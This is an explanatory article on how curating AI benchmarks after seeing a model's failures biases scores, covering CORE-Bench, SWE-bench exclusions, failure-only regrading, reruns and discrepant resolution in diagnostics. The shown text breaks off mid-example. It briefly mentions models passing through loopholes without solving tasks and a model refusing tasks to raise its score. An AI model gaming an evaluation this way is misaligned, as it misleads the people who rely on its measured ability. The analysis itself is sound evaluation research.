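# How curating a benchmark after seeing a model's failures biases its results

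## What a benchmark score estimates and where curation changes it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, together with a rule for marking the answers. Curating a benchmark means deciding which questions to include or remove and how to settle disputed answers. People often do part of this after seeing which questions a model got wrong. The model's score then tends to rise, even if every correction is right, because curators look for right answers marked wrong but never for wrong answers marked right.

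A case from December 2025 has most of the features of curation after seeing a model's failures. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent (a model that can run programs and complete many steps on its own) can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 78%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found faults in the grading and told the benchmark's builders. They checked the disputed answers by hand, marked the agent right on eight tasks, and removed one more task because its dataset was no longer online. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* announced the new score of 95%.

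The 78% was the share of tasks on which an automatic check accepted the agent's answer. The 95% is the share accepted on a slightly shorter list, using a human verdict for eight tasks and the automatic verdict for the rest. Each correction seems reasonable, since an agent can't download a dataset from a dead link. But the post describes no similar search for answers that the automatic check wrongly accepted, so the new figure may be close to the agent's true success rate or somewhat above it.

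### What the number stands for

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, along with its answer key or tests. The grader, which decides whether a model passes an item, can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Accuracy is the number of items passed divided by the number counted. Curation can change both numbers. Regrading an answer can change the number passed, and removing an item reduces the number counted, as well as the number passed if the model had passed that item.

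*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats each benchmark as a stand-in for something that can't be observed directly. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, stands in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its items are a sample from a much larger set of problems that could have been used, and how the builder chooses the sample affects what the score measures. School exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review drew any of their items at random.

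NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because it includes random variation in which questions were selected. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The larger margin does not account for the bias introduced when someone chooses questions after seeing the model's results.

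Grading adds a further gap, because the mark an answer receives can differ from whether the answer is actually correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) defines original accuracy as accuracy on the published answer key, and corrected accuracy as accuracy after people have fixed the errors they identified and removed the items they could not fix. Corrected accuracy is normally the better guide, but it still depends on which errors people looked for.

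A spurious failure is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key gave 96.124991 and further digits. A spurious pass is a wrong or incomplete answer that the grader marks right. TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, at one time counted empty responses as successes. An invalid item is one whose result, pass or fail, does not show whether the model has the ability being tested. The CORE-Bench task with the dead link is one example. The evaluation group METR found others, in which the instructions told the agent to reach a stated score but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

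The first two terms describe the mark on one answer, and the third describes the item itself. The same fault can often be classified either way, so the curator can choose between regrading the answer and dropping the item. Some cases are also open to dispute. Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and counts the result as a better solution for the customer. Someone who read the task as a test of following the policy would still mark the answer as a failure.

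### How SWE-bench works

Much of the evidence about curation comes from SWE-bench and its descendants, which test whether models can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from issues and pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An issue reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request proposes a change to the code, which the project's maintainers can accept. Each item in the benchmark pairs an issue with the accepted pull request that resolved it.

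The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write an edit that resolves the issue, without seeing the tests used to grade the edit. The tests come from the original project and fall into two groups, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they check that the edit has broken nothing else. An item counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of items resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 items.

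When a repair must pass every test, one bad test is enough to fail a correct repair. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The person who filed the issue reported that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code prints a deprecation warning (a notice that the setting will be removed) in the exact words the programmers chose in a discussion the model cannot read.

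Tests can also cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, describes items with this fault. SWE-bench Verified, another successor to SWE-bench, contains 500 of the original items that software developers had screened for faults.

### Where people step in

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a chain: a dataset, a prompt, a run of the model, a step that extracts and scores the answers, and a step that averages them. A change at any stage can alter the score even if the model stays the same. To study curation, we should ask who is acting at each stage and what that person can already see.

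Benchmark builders often collect items before any model has tried them. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and had no model results on them. But 42.6% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues reused data from existing ones, for which model scores may already be public. Anthropic advises teams that are testing their own agent to begin with "20-50 simple tasks drawn from real failures". This is a sensible way to find things to fix, but the pass rate on such a set doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds for its users.

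The builder then filters the candidate items. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and touched the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after the human repair. They dropped items if the software would not install or if no test changed from fail to pass. These rules depend only on the human repair and not on any model's answer. They also tried to drop items whose tests call a function that the human repair had introduced, because nobody could guess its name, but they missed at least one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an item from the code checker pylint whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and many valid repairs fail for that reason alone. A filter that ignores model results can miss faults like this, which somebody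 then finds later by reading failures. Adversarial filtering uses model results on purpose, with the builder keeping the items that a chosen model fails.

Benchmark builders, model developers or outsiders usually correct answer keys after release, when models have already answered the items. Checking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so reviewers use models to find the doubtful ones. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag labels in ten well-known test sets that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and human workers confirmed an error in 51% of the flagged cases on average. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in models' responses for the same purpose. Such a search is likely to miss wrong labels that match the model's predictions.

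A rise in scores after a correction does not prove bias, though. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorted all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, into verified, revised and uncertain. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average. Wrong answer keys lower models' scores, and a check that covers every item will restore some of the lost points.

Next somebody runs the model, usually its developer or an independent evaluator, and can see the results from then on. Faults in the set-up can change the score enormously. In one cybersecurity test that Berriche and colleagues examined, the official limit on answer length was below the minimum that the hosting service allowed, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model scored 0.3%, and 81.4% once they raised the limit. Nobody would object to that repair, but people look for such faults because the score is absurdly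 low, and a set-up that inflates the score doesn't prompt the same search. The set-up also had a large effect on CORE-Bench scores before any regrading. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark builders' own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The curator sees the most during regrading, when the item, the answer and the mark are all visible. The developer may regrade alone or, as with CORE-Bench, together with the builder. The standard advice for both is to check failures first. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends reading transcripts (the full records of what a model did), particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs. The CORE-Bench builders likewise stress manually checking the last unsolved tasks, where they say the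 cause is often a grading bug. This is a sound way to find spurious failures, but NAAIMES also warns of models that score highly through loopholes without solving the task, and those cases are marked as passes. If the curator reads only the failed transcripts, the correction can only raise the score, by an amount that depends on how often the grader errs in each direction.

The final choice is which results to report. The developer makes it for a product announcement and the builder for a leaderboard, and either may have already seen every result. The builder's scoring code can also make part of this choice in advance. In CTI-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, the code for one task excludes unreadable answers from the count. The model Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so the code reports 100%. Counting all the questions gives 0.2%. The choice is easier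 to see on the CORE-Bench leaderboard. *CORE-Bench Hard* lists both the automatic score for the Opus 4.5 run, 77.78%, and the score with manual validation, 95.5%. It lists only the automatic score for every other agent, so comparing the 95.5% with another agent's score mixes two scoring methods.

### Contamination, tuning and picking the best version

Curation bias can arise without any change to the model or its answers, because only the list of items and the marks change. Contamination changes the model, because its training data included the test items or their solutions. OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. Tuning to the test changes the set-up, because an evaluator adjusts prompts or settings on the same items that produce the final score. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report on another. Best-of-several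 reporting changes which version the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a company that privately tests 20 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers, and publishes only the best one. This raised the company's score by about 50 points.

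## Leaving items out of the count

Removing failed items from a benchmark can raise a model's score without any regrading. If a model passes c of n items, its score is c/n. Removing k of the items it failed changes the score to c/(n − k). For example, a model that passes 60 of 100 items scores 60%. If someone removes ten of the items it failed, the model still passes 60 items, but its score rises to 60/90, or 66.7%.

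In practice the removed items may include passes as well as failures, so a more general formula is useful. Let w be the share of items removed (k/n), s the model's score on the items that remain, and r its pass rate on the removed ones. The score on the full set is then the weighted average (1 − w)s + wr, and the removal changes the score by

s − [(1 − w)s + wr] = w(s − r)

In the example, w is 10%, s is 66.7% and r is zero, which gives the rise of 6.7 points. If six of the ten removed items had been passes, the new score would have been 54/90, or 60%, the same as before. If all ten had been passes, the score would have dropped to 50/90, or 55.6%.

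The effect therefore depends on how many items the curator removes and how differently the model performs on them than on the rest. The curator's motives don't matter, so removing ten broken items in good faith produces the same score as removing the same ten to flatter the model.

Removing items at random doesn't change the score on average, because the model tends to pass the removed items as often as the rest. A single random removal still shifts the score a little. For a model that passes about three-quarters of 500 items, dropping 23 at random typically raises or lowers the score by 0.4 percentage points.

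Leaving items out is harmful when the reason for excluding an item is influenced by, or correlated with, whether the model passed it. This is called outcome-dependent exclusion. A curator who never looks at the model's answers can still bias the score by removing items for a reason correlated with difficulty, such as a long running time.

Often r is unknown because there are no usable results for the removed items. But r must be between 0% and 100%, so the full-set score must lie between (1 − w)s and (1 − w)s + w. The width of this range is w, the share of items removed.

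### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The score covers 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so GPT-5 passed about 357. Its score on the full set would be about 71.5% if it failed all 23 omitted tasks and about 76.1% if it passed them all. It would have to pass about 17 of the 23 to stay at 74.9%.

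The omission attracted attention because GPT-5's lead was small. PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* that OpenAI had corrected a badly drawn chart and added a disclaimer about the 477 tasks. It compared GPT-5's 74.9% with the 74.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and quoted a critic who asked what the missing problems were. Anthropic was by then using all 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations. If so, GPT-5 would need to pass at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead.

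Another critic scored all 23 omitted tasks as failures, which put GPT-5 below Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper Anthropic model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), called this calculation "maximally uncharitable" and thought it invalid. The resulting score is correct as a lower limit but surely too low as an estimate, since a model that passes three-quarters of the other tasks is unlikely to fail every one of these. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* had included the same calculation for an earlier model. It reported a score of 54.6% on 477 tasks, or 52.1% with the missing tasks "conservatively scored as 0". The GPT-5 post has no such figure.

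OpenAI says it left the tasks out because they did not work on its own computers. The GPT-5 post describes them in one place as problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure" and in a footnote as problems that could not run there. If "solutions" means the human-written fixes that come with the benchmark, the rule is reasonable, because it doesn't depend on any model's answers and a task whose reference solution fails can't show much about a model.

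There is better evidence that GPT-5's failures did not determine the list. Both posts name the same 23 tasks, of which seven come from the plotting library matplotlib, four from the documentation tool Sphinx, and twelve from six other projects. OpenAI had therefore fixed the list nearly four months before it released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI also ran only 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini, two models released in between.

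This clears OpenAI of the worst suspicion, that it looked at GPT-5's results and dropped tasks the model failed. But the 23 omitted tasks may still be harder than average. If they are, every model scored without them gets a small advantage over every model scored on all 500.

How much the omission matters depends on which models are compared. OpenAI reports 69.1% for o3. Even if o3 had passed all 23 omitted tasks and GPT-5 had failed them all, GPT-5 would still be ahead, by 71.5% to 70.5%. GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points over Claude Opus 4.1 would disappear under a similar assumption, and it is no bigger than the typical effect of dropping 23 tasks at random.

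Independent tests of GPT-5 didn't settle its rank either, for reasons that have little to do with the 23 omitted tasks. The SWE-bench team (2025) ran it in a very simple scaffold at medium reasoning effort and found it level with Claude Sonnet 4 and behind Claude Opus 4. The testing company Vals AI put GPT-5 first, 3.8% ahead of the next-best model it had tested. In Epoch AI's results, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 59% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63%. Omitting the tasks could have added at most 3.4 points to OpenAI's figure, and changes in the set-up seem to matter at least as much.

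### Other subsets of the same benchmark

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, left tasks out, counting only 489 of the 500 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on how the model would have done on the other 11, its full-set score could lie anywhere in a range 2.2 points wide. For later models, Anthropic repaired its set-up and ran all 500 tasks, which is the best solution because it leaves nothing to estimate.

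Epoch AI counts 484 tasks, having left out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, typically because their tests need network access or because the old version of the code conflicts with the software the task specifies. It also amended the list of tests for one task it kept. Unusually, it then tried to work out how much the 16 exclusions matter.

In the worst case, a model that passes every counted task and fails all 16 of the others would score 100% instead of 96.8%. For a realistic case, Epoch AI looked at the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the 16 tasks do run. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scores 59.9% there on all the tasks and 59.8% without the 16, so excluding them lowered its score very slightly. By the formula above, it must have passed about ten of the 16, or 63%, close to its rate on the others.

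Epoch AI adds that models solved 11 of the 16 tasks in at least one run on the leaderboard. This shows that most of the 16 are solvable. It shows little else without the equivalent share for the other 484 tasks, because a task counts as solved if any one of the many models on the leaderboard passes it once. The GPT-5 mini comparison is more informative, but it covers only one model. A much stronger model might pass nearly all of the 484 tasks and still fail the five that no model had solved, in which case excluding the 16 would raise its score by about one percentage point.

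That possibility has become more important as scores have risen. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which means it failed 15 of the 500 tasks. A list of 23 omitted tasks could include all 15 and raise the score to 100%. OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark by then, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

### Timeouts and crashes

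The exclusions discussed so far remove the same tasks for every model. Exclusions that depend on what happened during a particular run are more troublesome. For example, an evaluator may drop every run that hit the time limit because the model never gave an answer. Hard tasks take longer, so this rule removes more hard tasks than easy ones, even though it doesn't mention passing or failing.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. Given enough time, a model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so its true success rate is 50%. It finishes all the easy tasks within the limit but runs out of time on half of the hard ones.

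| | Tasks | Timed out | Finished | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 75 | 45 |

If the evaluator counts the timeouts as failures, the model scores 45%, a little below its true rate. If the evaluator drops them, it scores 45 out of 75, or 60%. The timed-out tasks in this example are no harder than the other hard tasks. The score rises because easy tasks now make up two-thirds of the list instead of half. A second model with the same abilities that always finished in time would score 50%, so the slower model would appear 10 points better.

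Real agents probably gain more than this from the rule, because their timed-out runs would have been less likely to succeed. The SWE-bench team observes that "agents succeed fast, but fail slowly". An agent that has found a repair submits it and stops, while one that hasn't keeps trying until it runs out of steps or money. The team allows 250 steps per task, but most models reach most of their successes before step 50, so a limit on steps or time mainly stops runs that were going to fail.

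Results in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which introduced a harder benchmark of the same type, show how large the effect can be. In one set of runs, with a limit of 50 turns and two dollars per task, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of 731 tasks. In 394 of its 541 failures, it never submitted an answer. Counting only submitted answers would more than double the score, to about 56%. The paper kept these runs in the count, with good reason. When it used GPT-5 as a judge to sort the failures by cause, the judge attributed 380 of the 394 to incorrect use of the tools, which is the agent's own mistake.

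Some of the unsubmitted runs might have succeeded with a bigger budget. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in the paper's main results, for which the paper mentions no two-dollar cap. If the cap explains the difference, counting unfinished runs as failures understated what GPT-5 could do with more money, and dropping them would have overstated it by almost as much.

Leaving out crashes seems easier to justify, since the model doesn't cause a computer fault. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examined such failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off workspace with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped any container that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and as many as 6% of tasks failed for this kind of reason. The researchers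 then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the allowance to no limit.

Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of runs ended in an infrastructure error. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

Dropping crashed runs from the count can inflate a model's score. If a model scores 60% with crashes counted as failures, and 5.8% of its runs crash, dropping the crashes would raise its score to 63.7%. But when Anthropic gave the agent enough memory to avoid most of the crashes, any gain in its score was indistinguishable from noise. Nearly all of the extra 3.7 points would therefore come from removing failures from the count.

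Removing the limit entirely, instead of setting it at three times the allowance, cut infrastructure errors by a further 1.6 points, to 0.5%, and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. The extra memory prevented faults, but it also let the agent use methods that would not have fitted before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

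Whether a crash counts as an infrastructure error or a model failure can be a matter of judgement. Anthropic describes a task that requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish without trouble. If the benchmark is supposed to test work within a fixed budget, the first group has failed the task. An evaluator who drops those runs as infrastructure errors removes a real difference between models from the results.

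The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the memory, the score was 1.54 points higher across 227 tasks, each run ten times. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead below 3 points on tests like these unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have mostly repaired tasks instead of dropping them. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026. Eight had provided too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, and nine relied on outside software that had changed since the team built the benchmark. Most of the models the team retested scored higher afterwards, by up to 12.1%. Dropping the 28 tasks might also have raised scores, but repaired tasks still count towards the score, and models can still fail them.

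For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with generous resources and choosing limits that would not affect the results. Every task now has eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time, which largely avoids the question of how to count timeouts. The team also removed eight tasks, including two that all of the latest models had solved in all five attempts, to keep tasks that still separate models. Dropping those two is also outcome-dependent exclusion, but it lowers scores because every removed result is a pass.

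### Refusals, unreadable answers and reruns

Few timeouts remain in Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the remaining errors are mainly refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. Two of the eight removed tasks were removed because of refusals. A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task, so an evaluator could reasonably leave it out of a measure of ability, but it counts as a failure in a measure of how useful the model is. If the evaluator leaves refusals out, the limits from the start of this section apply. For example, a model that refuses 5% of the items and passes 80% of the rest could have a full-set score from 76% to 81%.

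Removing a refused task for every model, as the Terminal-Bench team did, at least means that all models are scored on the same tasks. If the task is removed only for the model that refused it, the models are scored on different tasks, and a model could raise its score by refusing tasks it would get wrong.

Unreadable answers have the same effect if the scoring code skips them, as in the CTI-Bench task where two readable answers out of 1,000 produced a score of 100%. A better method of extracting answers can often recover them, so the questions stay in the count and correct answers aren't marked wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 post describes using a model instead of a fixed text pattern to find the final answer in each response on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to about 54%, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than one point. GPT-4o had apparently been giving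 correct answers in a form that the pattern missed.

Rerunning failed tasks can bias a score even when the evaluator leaves no tasks out. Agents are partly random, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next. Suppose an evaluator reruns each failed task once, because the failure looked like a glitch, and keeps the second result if it is a pass. If the model passes a task with probability p, the chance of a recorded pass rises from p to p + (1 − p)p. A task the model solves half the time is then recorded as passed 75% of the time. Tasks it always or never solves are unaffected, so the gain depends on how many tasks the model solves only some of the time. If a model always solves 60 tasks out of 100, never solves 20 and solves the other 20 half the time, its expected score rises from 70% to 75%.

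Scores on real benchmarks vary enough between runs that rerunning only the failures can raise them substantially. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores from a single pass through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Rerunning only the failures gains at least as much as running the whole benchmark twice and publishing the better score, because it keeps the better result on every task.

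A rerun after a real fault need not cause bias. If a power cut stops 20 runs, the evaluator can repeat all 20 and keep the results, pass or fail, and the score will be as good an estimate as if the power had stayed on. Reruns do cause bias when the evaluator looks for faults only after a failure, because the evaluator then won't rerun a test that passed because of a glitch, such as one that crashed and reported success.

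## Reviewing only the items a model failed

Regrading answers can also raise a score. Reviewers usually start with the answers the grader rejected, because faults in the answer key or the tests are more likely to turn up among a model's failures than among its passes.

An item that a model failed is more likely than an average item to have a wrong answer key, and how much more likely depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard items, and a model's wrong answers never match a wrong key. Every model then fails all the items with wrong keys. A model whose true accuracy is 60% also fails 40% of the remaining items, which is 38% of the benchmark. It fails 43% of the benchmark in total, and wrong keys account for 5 of those 43 points, or about 12% of its failures. A model whose true accuracy is 95% fails only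 4.75% of the benchmark on items with correct keys, so wrong keys account for 5 of 9.75 points, or about half of its failures.

As models improve, a reviewer who checks only the failed items therefore finds more faulty ones for the same amount of work. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report that on most of the older benchmarks they cleaned, they attribute most model errors to bad labels or bad questions. Reviewing only failures also reduces the experts' workload. For this reason, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), who recruited physicists to audit six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, limited the review on four of them to questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

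Failure-only review means checking the items a model failed, correcting or removing some of them, and accepting its passes unchecked.

### How far the score rises

Let a be the share of items that the model truly answers right. Let f be the share of those right answers that the grader marks wrong, and g the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right. The model's passes are the right answers that the grader accepts plus the wrong answers that it accepts, so the observed score is

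a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

Spurious failures lower the score by af, and spurious passes raise it by (1 − a)g. A reviewer who checks every failure and never makes a mistake restores all of af. The score becomes

a + (1 − a)g

which is too high by (1 − a)g. Every correction was right, but the spurious passes still count and no spurious failures remain to offset them.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, with a = 0.80, f = 0.05 and g = 0.10. The grader sorts the answers like this:

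| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as a pass | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Marked as a failure | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The observed score is 78.0%. If the reviewer finds all 40 spurious failures and regrades them, the score rises to 82.0%. The true score is 80.0%, so the score was 2 points too low before the review and is 2 points too high after it.

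The reviewer can't tell how much error remains. Checking the 220 failures shows that 40 are spurious and 180 are genuine, but the 780 passes could contain no wrong answers, or 20, or 100. The reviewer knows only that the model is right on at most 820 items. If every failure is reviewed correctly, the resulting score is therefore an upper limit on the model's true score. The 95% for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench is also best read as an upper limit.

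The table also shows why so few people check the passes. Two in eleven failures are faulty, compared with one in 39 passes, so an hour spent on failures turns up about seven times as many grading errors. Reviewing only the failures makes sense for repairing the benchmark, but an accurate score also requires finding the rarer errors among the passes.

Removing the 40 spurious failures instead of regrading them gives 780/960, or 81.25%. This is lower than the regraded score of 82.0% because the removal drops 40 right answers. The model is actually right on 760 of the remaining 960 items, or 79.2%, so 81.25% is still about 2 points too high for those items.

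So far the reviewer has made no mistakes. Let e be the share of genuine failures that a reviewer wrongly excuses. This can easily happen when a question is loosely worded or the model defends a wrong answer well. The regraded score is then

a + (1 − a)g + e(1 − a)(1 − g)

If e is 0.10, the reviewer excuses 18 of the 180 genuine failures and the score rises to 83.8%. The reviewer can also leave a spurious failure uncorrected, which makes the rise smaller. No mistake by the reviewer can push the score below its original 78.0%, because the reviewer doesn't check the passes.

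### When the review still helps

The observed score was wrong too, so the review may still be an improvement. When the observed score is too low, its error is af − (1 − a)g. After a perfect failure-only review the error is (1 − a)g. The review brings the score closer to the truth when the second quantity is smaller, that is, when

af > 2(1 − a)g

The review brings the score closer to the truth only if spurious failures outnumber spurious passes by more than two to one. The example above has 40 and 20, so the review leaves the score as far from the truth as before. With 10 spurious passes instead of 20, the observed score would be 77.0% and the regraded score 81.0%, which is closer to the true score of 80.0%. With 40 spurious passes, the grader's errors would cancel out and the observed score would be correct, but the review would raise it to 84.0%.

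The condition is easier to meet for strong models, which give few wrong answers for the grader to accept. In the next table, f stays at 0.05 and g at 0.10, and only the model's true accuracy varies.

| True accuracy | Observed score | After perfect failure-only review |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 95.5% |

For the model that is 95% accurate, the review cuts the error from more than 4 points to half a point. For the models that are 40% and 60% accurate, the observed score is already too high, and the review raises it further.

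The type of grader matters at least as much. If the grader compares a long number with a key, a wrong answer will hardly ever match by accident, so g is close to zero and failure-only review comes close to the true score. Multiple choice is nearly as safe. Suppose there are four options, 5% of the keys are wrong, and the model picks at random among the three wrong options when it doesn't know the answer. When the key is wrong, a wrong answer will match it a third of the time, so g is a third of 5%, or about 1.7%. A model that is truly 80% accurate would score 76.3% before the review and 80.3% after it.

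This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to those of the person who wrote the key. But a misleading question may lead both to the same wrong answer, or the model may have learned the wrong answer from a published copy of the key. In both cases the model's answer is marked correct, so a review of its failures will miss the bad key.

Other graders are more lenient. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists several that can mark a response correct because it satisfies a superficial rule of the benchmark, even though it isn't the better answer. These include older AI judges and programs that check only the format of an answer. Incomplete software tests have a similar weakness.

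When the grader is a language model, researchers sometimes measure both error rates against human marks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes grading errors in the same way as this section, using sensitivity (1 − f) and specificity (1 − g). Its example judge rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If this judge marked a model that is truly 80% accurate, the observed score would be 72% + 6% = 78%, the same as in the earlier example. A perfect review of the failures would raise it to 86%. Failure-only review would therefore triple the size of the error here, from 2 points to 6, but leave it unchanged in the earlier example, even though both start with the same observed score and true accuracy.

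If f and g are known, no item-by-item regrading is necessary, because the formula for the observed score can be solved for a:

a = (observed score − g) / (1 − f − g)

With the judge above, this gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60, or 80%. But to measure g, people must check answers that are truly wrong, including some that the judge accepted, and failure-only review never includes the accepted ones. The error rates may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of rates for several models without a specific justification.

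Reviewer errors make the condition for improvement stricter. Spurious failures must exceed twice the spurious passes plus the genuine failures that the reviewer wrongly excuses. In the 1,000-item example with e at 0.10, there would have to be more than 58 spurious failures, but there are only 40.

The defence of reviewing only failures therefore holds when the model is strong, the grader is strict and the reviewers are careful. But nobody can confirm that g is low without checking some passes.

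### The same dispute in medical testing

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s under the name discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. A laboratory evaluates a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of an established test. The established test makes mistakes, so when the two disagree, the new test may be right. In discrepant resolution, the laboratory runs a third test, the resolver, only on the specimens where the first two disagree, and then recalculates the new test's performance. The new test corresponds to the AI model, the established test to the answer key, and the resolver to the human reviewer.

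Chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection, was a central case. The established test was cell culture, growing the bacteria in a laboratory. New tests copied the bacteria's genetic material until it was detectable, and they could find infections that culture missed. Each of those extra detections looked like a false alarm when judged against culture.

An imperfect established test, such as culture, could greatly distort the measured accuracy of a new one. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that detects 98% of infections but appears to detect only 67.1%. Laboratories therefore retested specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture, and counted the patient as infected if the retest agreed with the new test.

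The statistician Alula Hadgu criticized the practice in *The Lancet* in 1996 and in later articles, one of which calls it "a biased and an unscientific method" in its title. Hadgu objected that specimens were selected for rechecking based on the new test's own results. If both tests missed an infection, the patient was still counted as healthy and the new test's result as correct.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended discrepant analysis. They compared it with the real alternative, relying on culture, under conditions suited to testing for chlamydia. For specificity, the share of uninfected people whom the test correctly clears, the bias from discrepant analysis was small and generally less than that from relying on culture. Their findings were less reassuring for sensitivity, the share of infected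 people whom the test detects. The accuracy of that estimate depended critically on whether culture ever gave a positive result for an uninfected person, even rarely.

An example shows why such a small error matters. Suppose 500 people out of 10,000 are infected, and culture finds 400 of them. The new test finds 360 of those 400 and 90 of the 100 that culture missed, so its true sensitivity is 90%. It never gives a false alarm.

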